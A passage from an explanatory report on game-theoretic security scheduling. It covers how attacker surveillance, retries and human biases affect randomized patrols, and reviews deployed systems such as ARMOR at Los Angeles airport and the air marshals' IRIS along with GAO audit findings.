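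In their example, one guard protects two gates worth 1 and 0.99 to the attacker, who gets nothing at a guarded gate and begins with no opinion about where the guard stands. Let *x* be the probability that the guard is at the more valuable gate. After a single observation, the attacker goes to whichever gate was open. With probability *x* he saw the guard at the valuable gate and attacks the other, which is open with probability *x*. With probability 1 − *x* the reverse happens. The defender's expected payoff is

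−0.99*x*² − (1 − *x*)²

and the best she can do is −0.497, with the guard dividing his time almost equally.

If the attacker observes twice and sees the guard once at each gate, he thinks both are equally well protected and attacks the more valuable one. He attacks the less valuable gate only if he saw the guard at the more valuable gate both times. The defender can exploit this by raising *x* to about 0.61, which improves her payoff to −0.469. The attacker would have done better to look once, or to keep watching until he knew the odds, since a fully informed attacker also limits her payoff to −0.497.

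The trick depends on the defender knowing how often the attacker looks. If she sets *x* at 0.61, her payoff falls to −0.52 if he makes only one observation and to −0.60 if he knows the odds. An and colleagues warn that tuning *x* this finely could backfire badly when her estimate of how often he looks is slightly off.

The equivalence with Nash strategies covers an attacker who sees nothing and one who knows the defender's odds. It doesn't help the defender against an attacker with partial knowledge, because the best odds against that attacker can differ from the best odds against the other two.

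In randomly generated games, An and colleagues found much larger gains from planning for limited surveillance. Each game had five targets and one guard, with rewards between 0 and 100 and penalties between −100 and 0. Against an attacker who had made ten observations, a defender who planned for a fully informed one scored 26 points less than she could have. The shortfall was 41 points when she planned for only one observation, and 21 when she planned for ten and he made one. Overestimating how much he had observed generally did less harm than underestimating it. Tests with payoffs from the Los Angeles airport, for one dog team and eight terminals, showed a similar advantage over the standard schedule.

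These gains depend heavily on how slowly the attacker changes his beliefs. In the default setup, he starts out believing that the guard is equally likely to be at any target, and he gives that belief as much weight as 55 observations. If he then sees the guard at the same target ten times in a row, he still thinks there is only a 32 percent chance of finding the guard there. In the model, the defender also knows the attacker's initial belief. The advantage was smaller when that belief was closer to the schedule the software would compute, which is probably a more realistic starting point for an attacker who has read about such software.

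*Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013) lets the attacker decide after each observation whether to look again or attack, instead of fixing the number of observations in advance. Each observation delays him or risks someone noticing him, so the model deducts points from his payoff for each one. Each new observation changes his belief less than the last, but the deduction stays the same, so he must eventually stop. Suppose his payoffs for success and failure differ by 40 points at every target, each observation deducts 1 point, and there are five possible schedules, about which he starts with no opinion. By the paper's formula, he makes at most 35 observations, or at most five if each one deducts 4 points.

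Some modelers still assume a fully informed attacker. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) says that surveillance would probably not reveal the defender's odds in its setting, but it assumes the attacker knows them because relying on a weakness the attacker turns out not to have could have severe consequences.

### How much a long surveillance is worth

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, ask how much a defender can lose by keeping this simple assumption. They compare two defenders who face an attacker with *k* observations. One of them knows *k* and plans for it, and the other plans for an attacker who knows everything. The attacker takes what he has seen at face value, so a guard he saw on three days out of ten is, to him, there 30 percent of the time. If payoffs run from −1 to 1 and his gain is always her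 loss, the better-informed defender's advantage is at most

2√(ln(*mdk* + 1) / *k*) + 2 / (*mdk* + 1)

where *m* is the number of guards and *d* is the largest number of targets that one guard can cover.

The proof starts with a defender who assumes that the attacker knows her coverage probabilities. These limit what he can expect to gain at any target, so he can't hurt her more by knowing less. The better-informed defender can do better only by misleading the attacker into picking a target with more coverage than he thinks. If he underestimates its coverage by at most ε, she gains at most 2ε over the first defender, because a guard can change her payoff by at most 2.

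The attacker is unlikely to underestimate a target's coverage by much. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random observations, the chance that he underestimates a given target's coverage by more than ε after *k* observations is at most e^(−2ε²*k*). Only the *mdk* + 1 most valuable targets need checking, however many there are in total. He sees guards at no more than *mdk* targets in *k* observations, so at least one of these was unguarded every time he looked, and it looks at least as good to him as any less valuable target. Adding up the chances of a large error for these *mdk* + 1 targets and setting ε to √(ln(*mdk* + 1) / *k*) gives the formula.

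With one guard who covers one target, the bound is 0.88 for 20 observations. That is nearly half the distance between the best and worst possible outcomes, so it gives little assurance against an attacker who watches once a day for three weeks. The bound falls to 0.45 at 100 observations, 0.26 at 365 and 0.06 at 10,000, which would take 27 years at one observation a day. It is more useful where an attacker can easily make many observations.

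The true loss can be far smaller than the bound. For the gates worth 1 and 0.99, the bound at two observations is 2.15, more than the whole range of payoffs, while the actual loss is 0.028. But Blum and colleagues construct games in which the loss shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*k*, so no general bound could fall much faster than theirs. They also show that the loss can stay near one-half when the guards cover very many targets at once and the attacker sees few draws. With five observations, covering 126 targets at a time is enough to keep it there.

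The bound holds only if the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. Blum and colleagues point out that many systems in use, including PROTECT and TRUSTS, make this assumption. ARMOR's designers did not, so the bound doesn't apply to the airport police. Blum and colleagues give a counterexample with two gates that are equally attractive to the attacker, though the defender would much rather have one attacked than the other. In the standard solution, the defender makes the gates exactly equal and assumes the attacker will break the tie in her favor. An attacker who estimates the probabilities from an odd number of observations almost never sees a tie, and half the time attacks the gate that is worse for the defender.

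She could fix this by guarding the preferred gate slightly less, and she would lose almost nothing by doing so if he knows the odds. But the shift must be large enough for him to notice. After 20 observations, his estimate of a gate's coverage is typically off by about 11 percentage points, so he wouldn't notice a shift of one point. With enough observations, even a tiny shift works, and she gains nearly one-half compared with leaving the tie in place.

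### Seeing part of the draw

So far the attacker has studied past draws and struck on a later day. An, Kempe and colleagues state this premise in a footnote, where they assume that an attack is too complex for anyone to look at today's guard positions and immediately strike at a gap. Their attacker might watch the airport's entrances for 20 days, make a plan, and attack a week later. They base this assumption on real cases and the advice of security experts. One reason they give is that it is difficult to prepare a separate plan for every arrangement of guards the attacker might find.

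Much of the value of randomizing depends on the attacker not seeing the draw before he acts. Lin and colleagues argue that if he does see it, each draw is worth no more to the defender than if she used it every day. Her average over many draws can't be higher than the best of them, so she might as well use that one all the time.

In one of their examples, a single perfect sensor can watch one of two routes. If the attacker can see where it is, he takes the other route and the defender's payoff is −1. If she places the sensor by coin toss and hides the result, he finds both routes worth trying and sends an intruder down each. She catches one and misses the other, for a total payoff of 0.

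An attacker can benefit from seeing only part of the draw. Because the number of guards is fixed, learning whether one target is guarded tells him something about the others. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, prove that the defender can't avoid this if she uses all her guards and the target he observes is guarded on some days but not others. In the earlier case of three terminals and two dog units, an attacker who can check terminal 3 before choosing doubles his average gain, from 1.14 to 2.29.

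The usual algorithms make such leaks worse than necessary because they build the required coverage from as few schedules as possible, to keep the list easy to compute and store. Xu and colleagues give an example with two rangers who patrol four patches of forest in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. Three daily schedules are enough to produce the desired coverage, but a poacher who checks one patch in the morning can then always name a patch that will be empty in the afternoon. If he sees a ranger, only one schedule is possible, and it leaves two known patches empty later. If he doesn't, two schedules remain, and both leave the same patch empty. He needs to know how the patches are related, but not the exact odds.

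Their remedy is to keep the coverage probabilities and choose the most random mixture of schedules that produces them, called the maximum-entropy distribution. It spreads the probability over a great many schedules, so one sighting rules out few of them. In the earlier example from Xu and colleagues, a leak about one of four targets cut the defender's result to −1.33. Using all six pairings of targets with the same coverage raises it to −0.89. The best result, −0.33, requires changing the coverage.

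A defender could compute that best result if she knew which target leaks, but she usually doesn't. An attacker might also mislead her about what he is watching so that she moves guards away from the target he wants. The exact calculation also becomes too large to carry out. A full model of nine targets, nine time periods and two patrollers would have to track on the order of 10¹⁹ situations, while the maximum-entropy schedule takes a few seconds to compute. Finding the maximum-entropy schedule is intractable in the worst case too, but Xu and colleagues give fast methods for air marshals on round trips and for small numbers of guards. When they wrote, they were testing maximum-entropy scheduling for the air marshals' software.

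In *Adversarial patrolling games*, Vorobeychik, An and Tambe (2012) model a guard who walks from target to target along fixed paths, and an attacker who can see where the guard is and knows the odds of each next move. If the attack is instantaneous, the attacker waits until the guard is elsewhere and strikes. Randomization helps if the attack takes time, because the attacker can't tell whether the guard will come back before the attack is over. For example, if the guard has a one-in-four chance of arriving at each step, an attack that needs three steps succeeds 42 percent of the time, and an attack that needs ten succeeds less than 6 percent of the time.

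Patrols therefore work partly because attacks take time to plan or carry out, and a short automated attempt takes little time to do either.

### What failure costs

In the earlier example from Jain and colleagues, an attacker gains 30 if he succeeds and loses 10 if a guard stops him, so coverage above 75 percent makes the attack a losing proposition. In general, if success is worth *R* and capture costs *P*, he expects (1 − *c*)*R* − *cP* from an attempt at coverage *c*. This is negative when

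*c* > *R* / (*R* + *P*)

If the attacker loses nothing by failing, the right side equals 1, so no coverage below 100 percent deters him. The guard then only lowers his chance of success on each attempt. As he stands to lose more by failing, the coverage needed to deter him falls quickly. The last column of the table gives the number of guards needed to provide that coverage at ten equally valuable targets, if each guard covers one target at a time.

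| Attacker's loss if stopped (gain from success: 30) | Coverage at which he breaks even | Guards for ten targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 10 | 75% | 7.5 |
| 30 | 50% | 5 |
| 90 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 270 | 10% | 1 |

One guard who covers ten targets at random can thus do the work of ten, but only against an attacker who has a lot to lose. This assumes the attacker weighs his average gains against his average losses. The table is a poor fit for an attacker who expects to die whether or not he succeeds, since he loses little more by being captured than by failing.

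Charging an attacker for each attempt also deters him, even if he pays whether or not he succeeds. If a guard stops 95 percent of attempts, the attacker needs 20 on average to succeed once. If each attempt costs $1.50 and a success is worth $30, he breaks even on average. If each attempt costs one cent, he spends an average of 20 cents to gain $30.

### Many attempts

If failure has no consequences and the attacker can try again, the chance that a guard stops one attempt is a poor measure of protection. Suppose the guard stops each attempt with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5 percent for one attempt, 40 percent for ten, 51 percent for 14 and 99.4 percent for 100.

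Now suppose that the defender removes him for good after his third failure. With the same guard, his chance of ever succeeding is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent. To get the same protection against 100 attempts without removing anyone, she would need to cut the guard's error rate from one in 20 to about one in 650.

Removal may also be a matter of chance, as when rangers find a snare but only sometimes the person who set it. If each failure gets the attacker removed with probability *r* and he otherwise keeps trying forever, he eventually succeeds with probability

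0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95*r*)

The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 34 percent if one failure in ten leads to removal and 84 percent if one in a hundred does. Even the lower removal rate prevents some successes that would otherwise be certain, but only a fairly high rate makes much difference.

These figures apply to one attacker who can't return under a new name. If he can, 33 identities with three attempts each give him 99 attempts, and his chance of success is again 99.4 percent. The chance is the same if 33 different people make three attempts each and any one success does the damage. In both cases the risk depends on the total number of attempts, so a limit on each person helps only if it keeps that total down.

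A penalty for failure can deter an attacker even without a limit on attempts. Suppose he gains 30 if he succeeds, loses 10 if he is stopped, and has a 95 percent chance of being stopped. Each attempt is then worth −8 to him on average, no matter how many he has already made, so permission to make 100 attempts is worth nothing to him. If failure carries no penalty, each attempt is worth 1.50 on average, and he makes as many as he can.

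### A fresh draw or a fixed one

The formula 1 − 0.95ⁿ applies when each attempt meets a new random draw. A defender could instead make one draw and keep it for many attempts. Which is better for her depends on what the attacker does after a failure. For example, she might assign 19 guards at random to 20 gates, leaving one open. The attacker can't see the guards, and he can either repeat the same gate or try a new one each time.

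| Attempts | New draw each time | One fixed draw, same gate repeated | One fixed draw, new gate each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 5% | 15% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% | 100% |

With a fixed draw, an attacker who keeps trying the same gate either gets in the first time or never does. One who tries each gate in turn will find the open one by the twentieth attempt, and can keep using it until the defender draws again. New draws prevent this kind of search because the open gate may change between attempts. But they also let an attacker get in eventually by trying the same gate over and over. An attacker with only three attempts has about the same chance with new draws as with a fixed one, provided he tries a different gate each time.

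Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) that defenses for image classifiers, programs that decide what a picture shows, should use fixed random draws. Some of these defenses add random noise to a picture to disrupt tampering. If the noise is new each time and the classifier gets a tampered picture right with probability *p*, it gets it right *N* times in a row with probability *p*ᴺ, which shrinks as the attacker keeps trying. Lucas and colleagues call the attacker's advantage from retrying the "nag factor", after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. If the classifier always uses the same noise, submitting the same picture again gives the same result.

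They tested this on a defense that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. Even with 100 copies per vote, the version that drew new noise for each vote resisted repeated attempts less well than the version with fixed noise. But their persistent attacker only resubmits the same picture, like the one who returns to the same gate. The test doesn't show how well the fixed version would resist someone who submits a slightly different picture each time.

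In most patrol models, an attacker rarely gets to try twice against the same randomly drawn schedule. Each schedule lasts for a shift or a day, so an attacker who needs a week to prepare faces a new one each time he tries. But a poacher who sets ten snares in one morning makes ten attempts against the same schedule. If the ranger's route misses the part of the forest where he set them, the ranger may find none of them.

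Making a new draw for each attempt doesn't guarantee that the attempts are independent either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defenses of machine-learning models, warns against trusting a defense just because it has an enormous number of possible draws. An attacker can often build one input that works against a moderate number of draws and find that it also works against draws he has never seen. In the example with the gates, this would be a tunnel that bypasses them all, so shuffling the guards would not affect it.

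Attempts are also far from independent if some goals are harder than others. A defense might stop 95 percent of attempts because nine goals in ten are out of reach and attempts at the tenth succeed half the time. Someone with 100 attempts at a randomly chosen goal then succeeds about 10 percent of the time, while the formula predicts 99.4 percent. The defender can't tell from an average over many goals which of these situations she is in, so she has to measure success at different numbers of attempts.

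The formula underestimates the attacker's chance of success if he learns from failure. If his chance starts at 5 percent and rises by one percentage point after each failure, he succeeds within ten attempts 63 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if he learns nothing. Attackers may also learn from each other or act together. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) allows for this in a repeated game with several attackers, whose types and attack intensities can be correlated in any way. A defender who treats such attackers as independent could badly misjudge the chance that many of them succeed in the same round.

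## Laboratory games with human attackers

The theory so far concerns attackers who calculate well, even when they know little. To find out how people behave, researchers have paid volunteers to attack targets guarded on computed schedules. The players see what each target is worth, learn something about the guards and pick one target. Most of these experiments come from Tambe's group, and many are modeled on the Los Angeles airport, with three guards protecting eight targets that represent its terminals.

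### Pirates and doors

In the main study of *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (2010), Pita, Jain and colleagues recruited 178 engineering students at the University of Southern California. Each student tried to steal treasure from behind one of eight doors while pirates guarded three of them. The screen showed both sides' rewards and penalties. Before choosing, players saw either no information about the pirates' schedule, 5 past draws from it, 20 past draws, or the exact probability that each door was guarded. They started with $8, gained or lost 15 cents per point over 14 games, and took home $13.09 on average. Forty people played each combination of payoffs, schedule and amount of observation.

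The schedules came from DOBSS (the solver behind ARMOR), from simple rules such as equal odds, and from COBRA, a new algorithm for imperfect attackers. In one set of payoffs for the eight doors, with the exact odds shown on screen, the pirates averaged −2.19 under DOBSS and −0.33 under the best version of COBRA. The predicted average for DOBSS was 0.39.

| Door | Player's payoff, unguarded / guarded | DOBSS coverage | Player expects | Pirates expect | COBRA coverage | Player expects | Pirates expect |
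|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 / −3 | 45% | 1.4 | 0.36 | 23% | 3.2 | −0.30 |
| 7 | 10 / −4 | 61% | 1.4 | 0.39 | 55% | 2.3 | −0.30 |
| 8 | 3 / −3 | 27% | 1.4 | −4.57 | 40% | 0.6 | −3.32 |

DOBSS made six doors equally attractive to players and relied on them to break the tie in the pirates' favor by choosing door 7. Only 5 of the 40 players did so, as many as would be expected if they had picked at random. This was hardly irrational, because door 8 was worth as much to them as door 7, and they had no reason to care that the pirates would lose far more there. Random picking would have given the pirates a payoff of −1.51, so their actual payoff of −2.19 suggests that many players favored doors 1 and 8, which had few guards or none.

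COBRA allows for any choice within 2.5 points of the player's best and optimizes against whichever of those choices hurts the defender most. Here it took guards away from door 3, where the pirates lose only 1 point to a theft, and put more at door 8. That made door 3 clearly the best choice and door 8 a poor one. Of the 40 players, 38 chose one of the five doors where the pirates' expected score was −0.30. A perfectly rational player would also have chosen door 3, so much of COBRA's advantage here can be explained without a theory of human error.

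Pita and colleagues designed three of their four payoff sets so that small departures from the predicted choice would hurt the defender, so the gap of 1.86 points is probably larger than it would be in a typical game. In another of these three sets, DOBSS did significantly better than COBRA against players who knew the odds. A different COBRA setting later scored −1.35 on the same payoffs with 40 new players, compared with −1.50 for DOBSS, but the researchers tried that setting because the first result had been poor.

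### Anchoring on equal odds

COBRA also allows for anchoring, a tendency to start by assuming equal odds and to move away from that assumption too slowly. If a door's true coverage is *c*, the player acts as if it were

α × (average coverage) + (1 − α) × *c*

where α runs from 0, for someone who sees the odds correctly, to 1, for someone who ignores them. With three guards and eight doors, average coverage is 37.5 percent. At α = 0.5, a player facing the DOBSS schedule would take door 7's coverage for 49 percent when it is 61, and door 8's for 32 percent when it is 27. He would then expect 3.1 points at door 7 and 1.1 at door 8, although the two are really worth the same to him.

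A defender who counts on this can put extra guards at the tempting doors without scaring attackers off. In one set of payoffs, COBRA with α = 1 guarded the three most valuable doors every day and left the other five open. Of the 40 players who had seen nothing of the schedule, 25 chose a guarded door. The pirates averaged 0.70, compared with −1.46 with α = 0. But equal odds are a sensible guess for someone who has seen nothing, so this is weak evidence of a bias. Anyone who had watched for a few days could also have robbed an open door without risk.

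The payoffs in which the player's gain was the pirates' loss give a cleaner test, because COBRA's allowance for near-best choices makes no difference there. A schedule built for α = 0.75, which assumes that players misjudge the odds, did significantly better than the others against players who had seen five draws. It did worse than DOBSS against players who had seen 20 draws or knew the odds.

Oddly, in the two sets of payoffs where departures hurt most, schedules built for α of 0.37 or 0.54 beat the α = 0 version even when players could read the exact odds and had nothing to estimate. Pita and colleagues suggest that people find complicated odds hard to evaluate. The broken ties in the table seem to explain at least part of the result.

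### Noisy choices and subjective values

COBRA guards against some of an attacker's possible choices and ignores the rest, whereas quantal response, the model behind PROTECT, gives every target some chance of attack. In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013), Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues extended a 2011 experiment comparing the two. They recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 80 to 91 of them played each game. Players saw the probability that each target was guarded but didn't learn how they had done until the end. They earned 50 cents plus a cent per point, which added about $1.45 over 40 games.

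Yang and colleagues used earlier games to estimate λ, the parameter for how reliably players pick the better target, at 0.55. At that value, people choose a gate worth one point more than another about 1.7 times as often. Schedules computed for λ = 0.55 did significantly better than COBRA in five of seven sets of payoffs and better than DOBSS in six, with no significant difference in the rest. In one game, COBRA left a gate almost unguarded because an attacker could gain only 1 point there and could lose 10. About one player in ten attacked it, and the defender lost 6 points each time an attack succeeded.

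Quantal response soon lost its lead to MATCH, an algorithm that Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, built without any model of how people choose. It limits what the defender loses when the attacker departs from his best choice to a multiple of what he loses himself. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, answered with a better model of people. They kept the noise but replaced the expected payoff with a "subjective utility" that simply adds up what the player sees:

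−9.85 × coverage + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

They estimated these weights from the choices of 33 people. Suppose gate A has 50 percent coverage, a reward of 10 and a penalty of −4, while gate B has 20 percent coverage, a reward of 3 and a penalty of −3. Gate A is worth 3 points on average and gate B 1.8, so quantal response with λ = 0.76, the value Nguyen and colleagues used for comparison, predicts that 71 percent of players will choose A. The subjective utilities are −1.83 for A and −1.31 for B, so the predicted share choosing B is 63 percent. Ten extra percentage points of coverage lower the subjective utility of every gate by the same amount, but they lower the expected payoff more at gates with larger rewards and penalties.

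A statistical test compared both models' predictions with players' actual choices in 100 other sets of payoffs. The new model's predictions passed in 51 percent of cases, and those of ordinary quantal response passed in 8 percent. Nguyen and colleagues then ran new games on Mechanical Turk with at least 45 players in each, paying $1 plus a bonus. Schedules based on subjective utility did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and worse in one. Across all their experiments, 547 people played 11,102 games.

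The researchers also recruited 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. These experts were somewhat more rational, with a λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77 for the Mechanical Turk players. With weights fitted to the experts, the formula predicts that 53 percent would choose gate A in the example. Against the experts, schedules based on the original weights beat DOBSS in all 22 sets of payoffs, and the difference was significant in 19. Their lead over MATCH shrank to six significant wins against three losses. Expertise seems to reduce departures from perfect play but not eliminate them.

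### Players who come back

In all these games, a player's results did not affect the next schedule he faced. Kar, Fang and colleagues, in *A Game of Thrones* (2015), had the same people play five rounds over several weeks. As poachers, the players chose one of 25 cells on a park map to set a snare for a hippopotamus, knowing the odds that one of nine rangers would be there. Between 42 and 49 people started in each setting, and about 38 finished. Players earned 50 cents a round, $2.50 for completing all five and a performance bonus, for an average of $7.60.

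Players chose a cell with similar coverage, animals, distance and penalty in the next round 75 percent of the time after a success and 52 percent of the time after a failure. Kar and colleagues plausibly interpret this as learning from results. However, players who prefer lightly guarded cells succeed more often, and some of them may have just kept to that preference.

The defender also learned, by fitting a model to each round's attacks and using it to compute new patrol probabilities for the next. At first this worked badly. In one park, the schedule updated with a subjective-utility model scored −5.26 in the second round, while a schedule that used no data and minimized the harm from the worst possible attack scored −0.18. Kar and colleagues attribute the poor result to the narrow range of coverage in the first round, which had shown how players reacted to only a few levels of coverage.

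Their own model, SHARP, raises the appeal of cells where attacks have succeeded, lowers it where they have failed, and gives these adjustments less weight in early rounds. It scored −0.10 in that second round and did better than the other learned models throughout. A version of subjective utility that PAWS had been based on did worst in both parks where they tested it.

The results from returning players also complicate the anchoring explanation. The formula from Nguyen and colleagues, when fitted to the first round, gave coverage a positive weight, which implies that players preferred guarded cells. In fact, they avoided heavily guarded cells and treated low and moderate coverage much alike. Kar and colleagues therefore added a curve for perceived odds. With one set of their fitted values, players perceive 20 percent coverage as 12 percent and 70 percent as 82 percent. Anchoring would push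 both numbers the other way, toward the average of 36 percent. The games differ in many ways, but a defender can't safely assume that even the direction of the error will be the same from one experiment to another.

### What the players risked

The researchers set the payoffs and decided how much each player saw, so they could attribute changes in behavior to observation, which crime records rarely allow. The results also contradict a model in which every attacker finds his best target and breaks ties in the defender's favor. They are weaker evidence of how large a real attacker's errors would be.

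A student caught by a pirate lost at most 60 cents, out of money the experimenters had just given him. The Mechanical Turk players in Yang and colleagues' games lost at most ten cents. Every player also had to attack something, so the games can show where guards divert an attack but not whether the prospect of capture would have prevented it. Unlike hijackers and poachers, the players knew exactly what they stood to gain or lose at each target. They also made only one attempt per round.

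The published margins also warrant some caution, because COBRA, quantal response, MATCH, subjective utility and SHARP each came out ahead in the paper that introduced it. Yang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues selected payoffs for which the competing schedules differed clearly. This helps distinguish the models, but it probably exaggerates how much a typical defender would gain by switching.

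### Attackers that search by trial

Much of what these games measure is error in a single choice, which has a different effect when an attacker can try repeatedly. About one player in ten attacked the unpromising gate that COBRA had left almost unguarded. A program with the same 10 percent chance of choosing that gate on each of 100 attempts would almost certainly attack it at least once. Under the schedule with five open doors, 25 of 40 students were caught, but a program that tries a different door each time gets in by its fourth attempt. The program doesn't need to estimate the odds, so anchoring can't distort its choices.

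*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes a method for inferring the biases of human hackers as they attack a network. The method raises a hacker's score for confirmation bias when the hacker keeps using an action that works less often than the hacker expected. If each attempt uses almost no resources and has an independent chance of success, that persistence may be the best policy rather than a bias.

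A language model that chooses the attacks might still pick up human habits from its training text. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had people and models play rock-paper-scissors under identical conditions. Like people, the models switched strategies in response to earlier results, but they followed such rules more rigidly and adjusted less when the game changed. This rigidity could make them easier to predict, at least until someone changes the model or its instructions.

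No published study seems to have had a language model pick targets against a computed patrol schedule. The nearest is *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (Proverbio, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025), in which four models played two games between attackers and defenders of computer systems. The payoffs varied with the language of the prompt, the personality assigned to the model and whether it was told about repeated rounds. In *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025), a language model also plays the attacker, sending fraudulent emails, but the attacker moves first.

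*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds no single stable pattern in how language models play strategic games. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) estimates λ for language models from their play in a bluffing game, but warns against comparing it with human estimates, partly because the calculation includes a bonus for bluffing that the game never awarded.

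A defender who fits a schedule to one model's habits may thus have to start again with the next model or prompt, and the −5.26 in Kar and colleagues' second round shows how much a bad fit can hurt her. In simulations of decoys for industrial networks, *Beyond Best Response* (2026) finds that planning for an imperfect attacker gives some protection against modeling him wrongly. Its λ comes from work on physical security, though, and the paper says it should be estimated from cyberattacks. If the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss, she doesn't need λ. As Pita and colleagues point out, a schedule built for a perfect attacker is then safe, because any mistake he makes can only help her.

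## Records from airports, air marshals and ports

Unlike the players in the laboratory games, real attackers can choose not to attack, and they may be imprisoned or killed if they make a mistake. Airport police, air marshals and the Coast Guard have used computed schedules against them since 2007 and have released some of their records. These records describe the patrols fairly well but contain hardly any attacks, so they provide little direct evidence of whether the patrols prevented any.

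### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, report that before ARMOR, the airport police set up one checkpoint a day and left it in place all day. They moved it between roads in the near-regular rotation that helped Jain and colleagues' simulated attacker.

In that simulation, the police had only one checkpoint for five inbound roads, so their results were mostly negative even with the computed schedule. The simulation shows that someone could have exploited the old roster, but there is no sign that anyone did.

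Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that ARMOR began scheduling checkpoints on a trial basis in August 2007 and dog patrols that November. The police also began moving checkpoints during the day, and a larger security budget paid for several at once. By January 2009, officers at ARMOR's checkpoints had inspected 285,589 vehicles, or more than 500 a day.

They also found more violations. The clearest published figures are for drug offenses.

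| | Old roster | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 17, 2006 to July 31, 2007 | January 2 to December 31, 2008 |
| Checkpoints | One a day | Several a day |
| Drug offenses found | 4 | 30 |
| Drug offenses per month | 0.26 | 2.5 |

The second period is shorter, so the monthly rate rose more than the totals did, by a factor of almost ten. But if officers inspected ten times as many vehicles a day, they would have found ten times as many offenses without choosing their roads any better. There seems to be no published count of inspections under the old roster. With five roads, the number of checkpoints open at once can't have risen more than fivefold, though their hours and staffing may also have changed. The earlier rate is also based on only four offenses, so chance could have made it look much lower than it was. Jain and colleagues warn against drawing too many conclusions, because the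 number of checkpoints was not constant.

In January 2009, seven checkpoint stops turned up firearms, with 22 guns found in one stop. Three of the stops led to no arrest, and the published list doesn't connect any of the seven to a planned attack. Taylor and colleagues call the results encouraging and write that the checkpoints appear to be catching potential attackers at a high rate, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how many weapons got past the checkpoints.

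It isn't clear whether a better schedule should produce more arrests or fewer. Arrest figures leave out attackers who study the checkpoints and give up, and people caught with drugs in their cars probably haven't been studying the checkpoints.

In November 2013, a gunman killed a TSA agent at the airport and wounded two officers and a passenger. LAist reports that airport police had decided months earlier to let officers roam the terminals instead of staying at the security checkpoints, and that two officers had gone on break and were not in the terminal. The shooting is a poor test of ARMOR, which was built to schedule road checkpoints and dog teams. But it does suggest that an officer who could be anywhere may be far away when needed, a risk that the patrol models mostly leave out.

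### Air marshals and the missing effectiveness data

In 2006, before the air marshals had IRIS, a federally funded research institute recommended that they choose flights more randomly, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO 2009), which audits federal agencies for Congress. When IRIS was ready, the Federal Air Marshal Service ran its own evaluation and told Jain and colleagues that the software met its requirements. It then began the pilot program but did not disclose any details of the evaluation.

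GAO's *Federal Air Marshal Service* (2016) describes how officials used IRIS several years later. Each quarter, they reviewed intelligence and decided what share of flights to each country and airport to cover. They revisited these decisions monthly and then selected particular international flights. They then ran the proposed flights through a computer program to make sure the pattern wasn't predictable. A footnote identifies the program as Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling (IRIS).

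IRIS was designed to weigh each flight's risk and compute the odds of assigning marshals to it. By 2016, people seem to have been making many of those choices before the program ran, so it may have been doing a simpler job. IRIS also didn't control some of the largest choices. GAO found that the service divided its marshals between domestic and international flights according to its travel budget and staff numbers, without considering risk. Even perfect odds for international flights can't correct a poor division between the two. The service also relied on the judgment of 30 experts to choose which parts of the country to focus on, and it kept no written reasons for its choice of foreign destinations.

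A year later, auditors asked the TSA, which runs the air marshal service, for evidence that six of its security measures worked. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017), the TSA had data on four of them, such as how often screeners found the dangerous objects that undercover testers carried. It had no such data on air marshals, who cost about $800 million a year. The service's only performance score measured whether marshals had covered as many flights as planned.

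Officials said the marshals' main contribution was to deter attacks. They pointed out that nobody had hijacked a US airliner since 2002, but had no specific evidence that marshals were the reason. Since 2001, the TSA has also expanded passenger screening, and cockpits now have hardened doors and sometimes armed pilots.

GAO accepted that deterrence is hard to measure but suggested ways to approach it, such as having testers play would-be attackers in simulated scenarios. Officials at a research center funded by the Department of Homeland Security proposed letting undercover testers choose their own method of attack, to see which security measures they avoid.

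*Federal Air Marshal Service* (Sherman, 2024), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that the TSA had since commissioned several studies, including one on "threat shifting", or how attackers respond to the security they perceive. TSA officials said they had used the studies in their decisions, and GAO considered its recommendation fulfilled. The testimony doesn't include the studies' findings.

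Two months earlier, the department's inspector general had found that the TSA still had no baseline goals for measuring how effective marshals were in their daily work. According to Government Executive's *TSA hasn’t assessed whether deploying air marshals to the border negatively impacts* (2024), the agency therefore couldn't tell whether sending marshals to the Mexican border had made flights less safe.

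Some critics think the service isn't worth its cost. Writers for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimate that marshals are on not much more than 5 percent of flights. If those odds applied to every flight, they would deter an attacker only if he stood to lose at least 19 times as much from capture as he could gain from success. Coverage is presumably higher on flights the service considers risky, but even much higher coverage might not deter a hijacker who expects to die.

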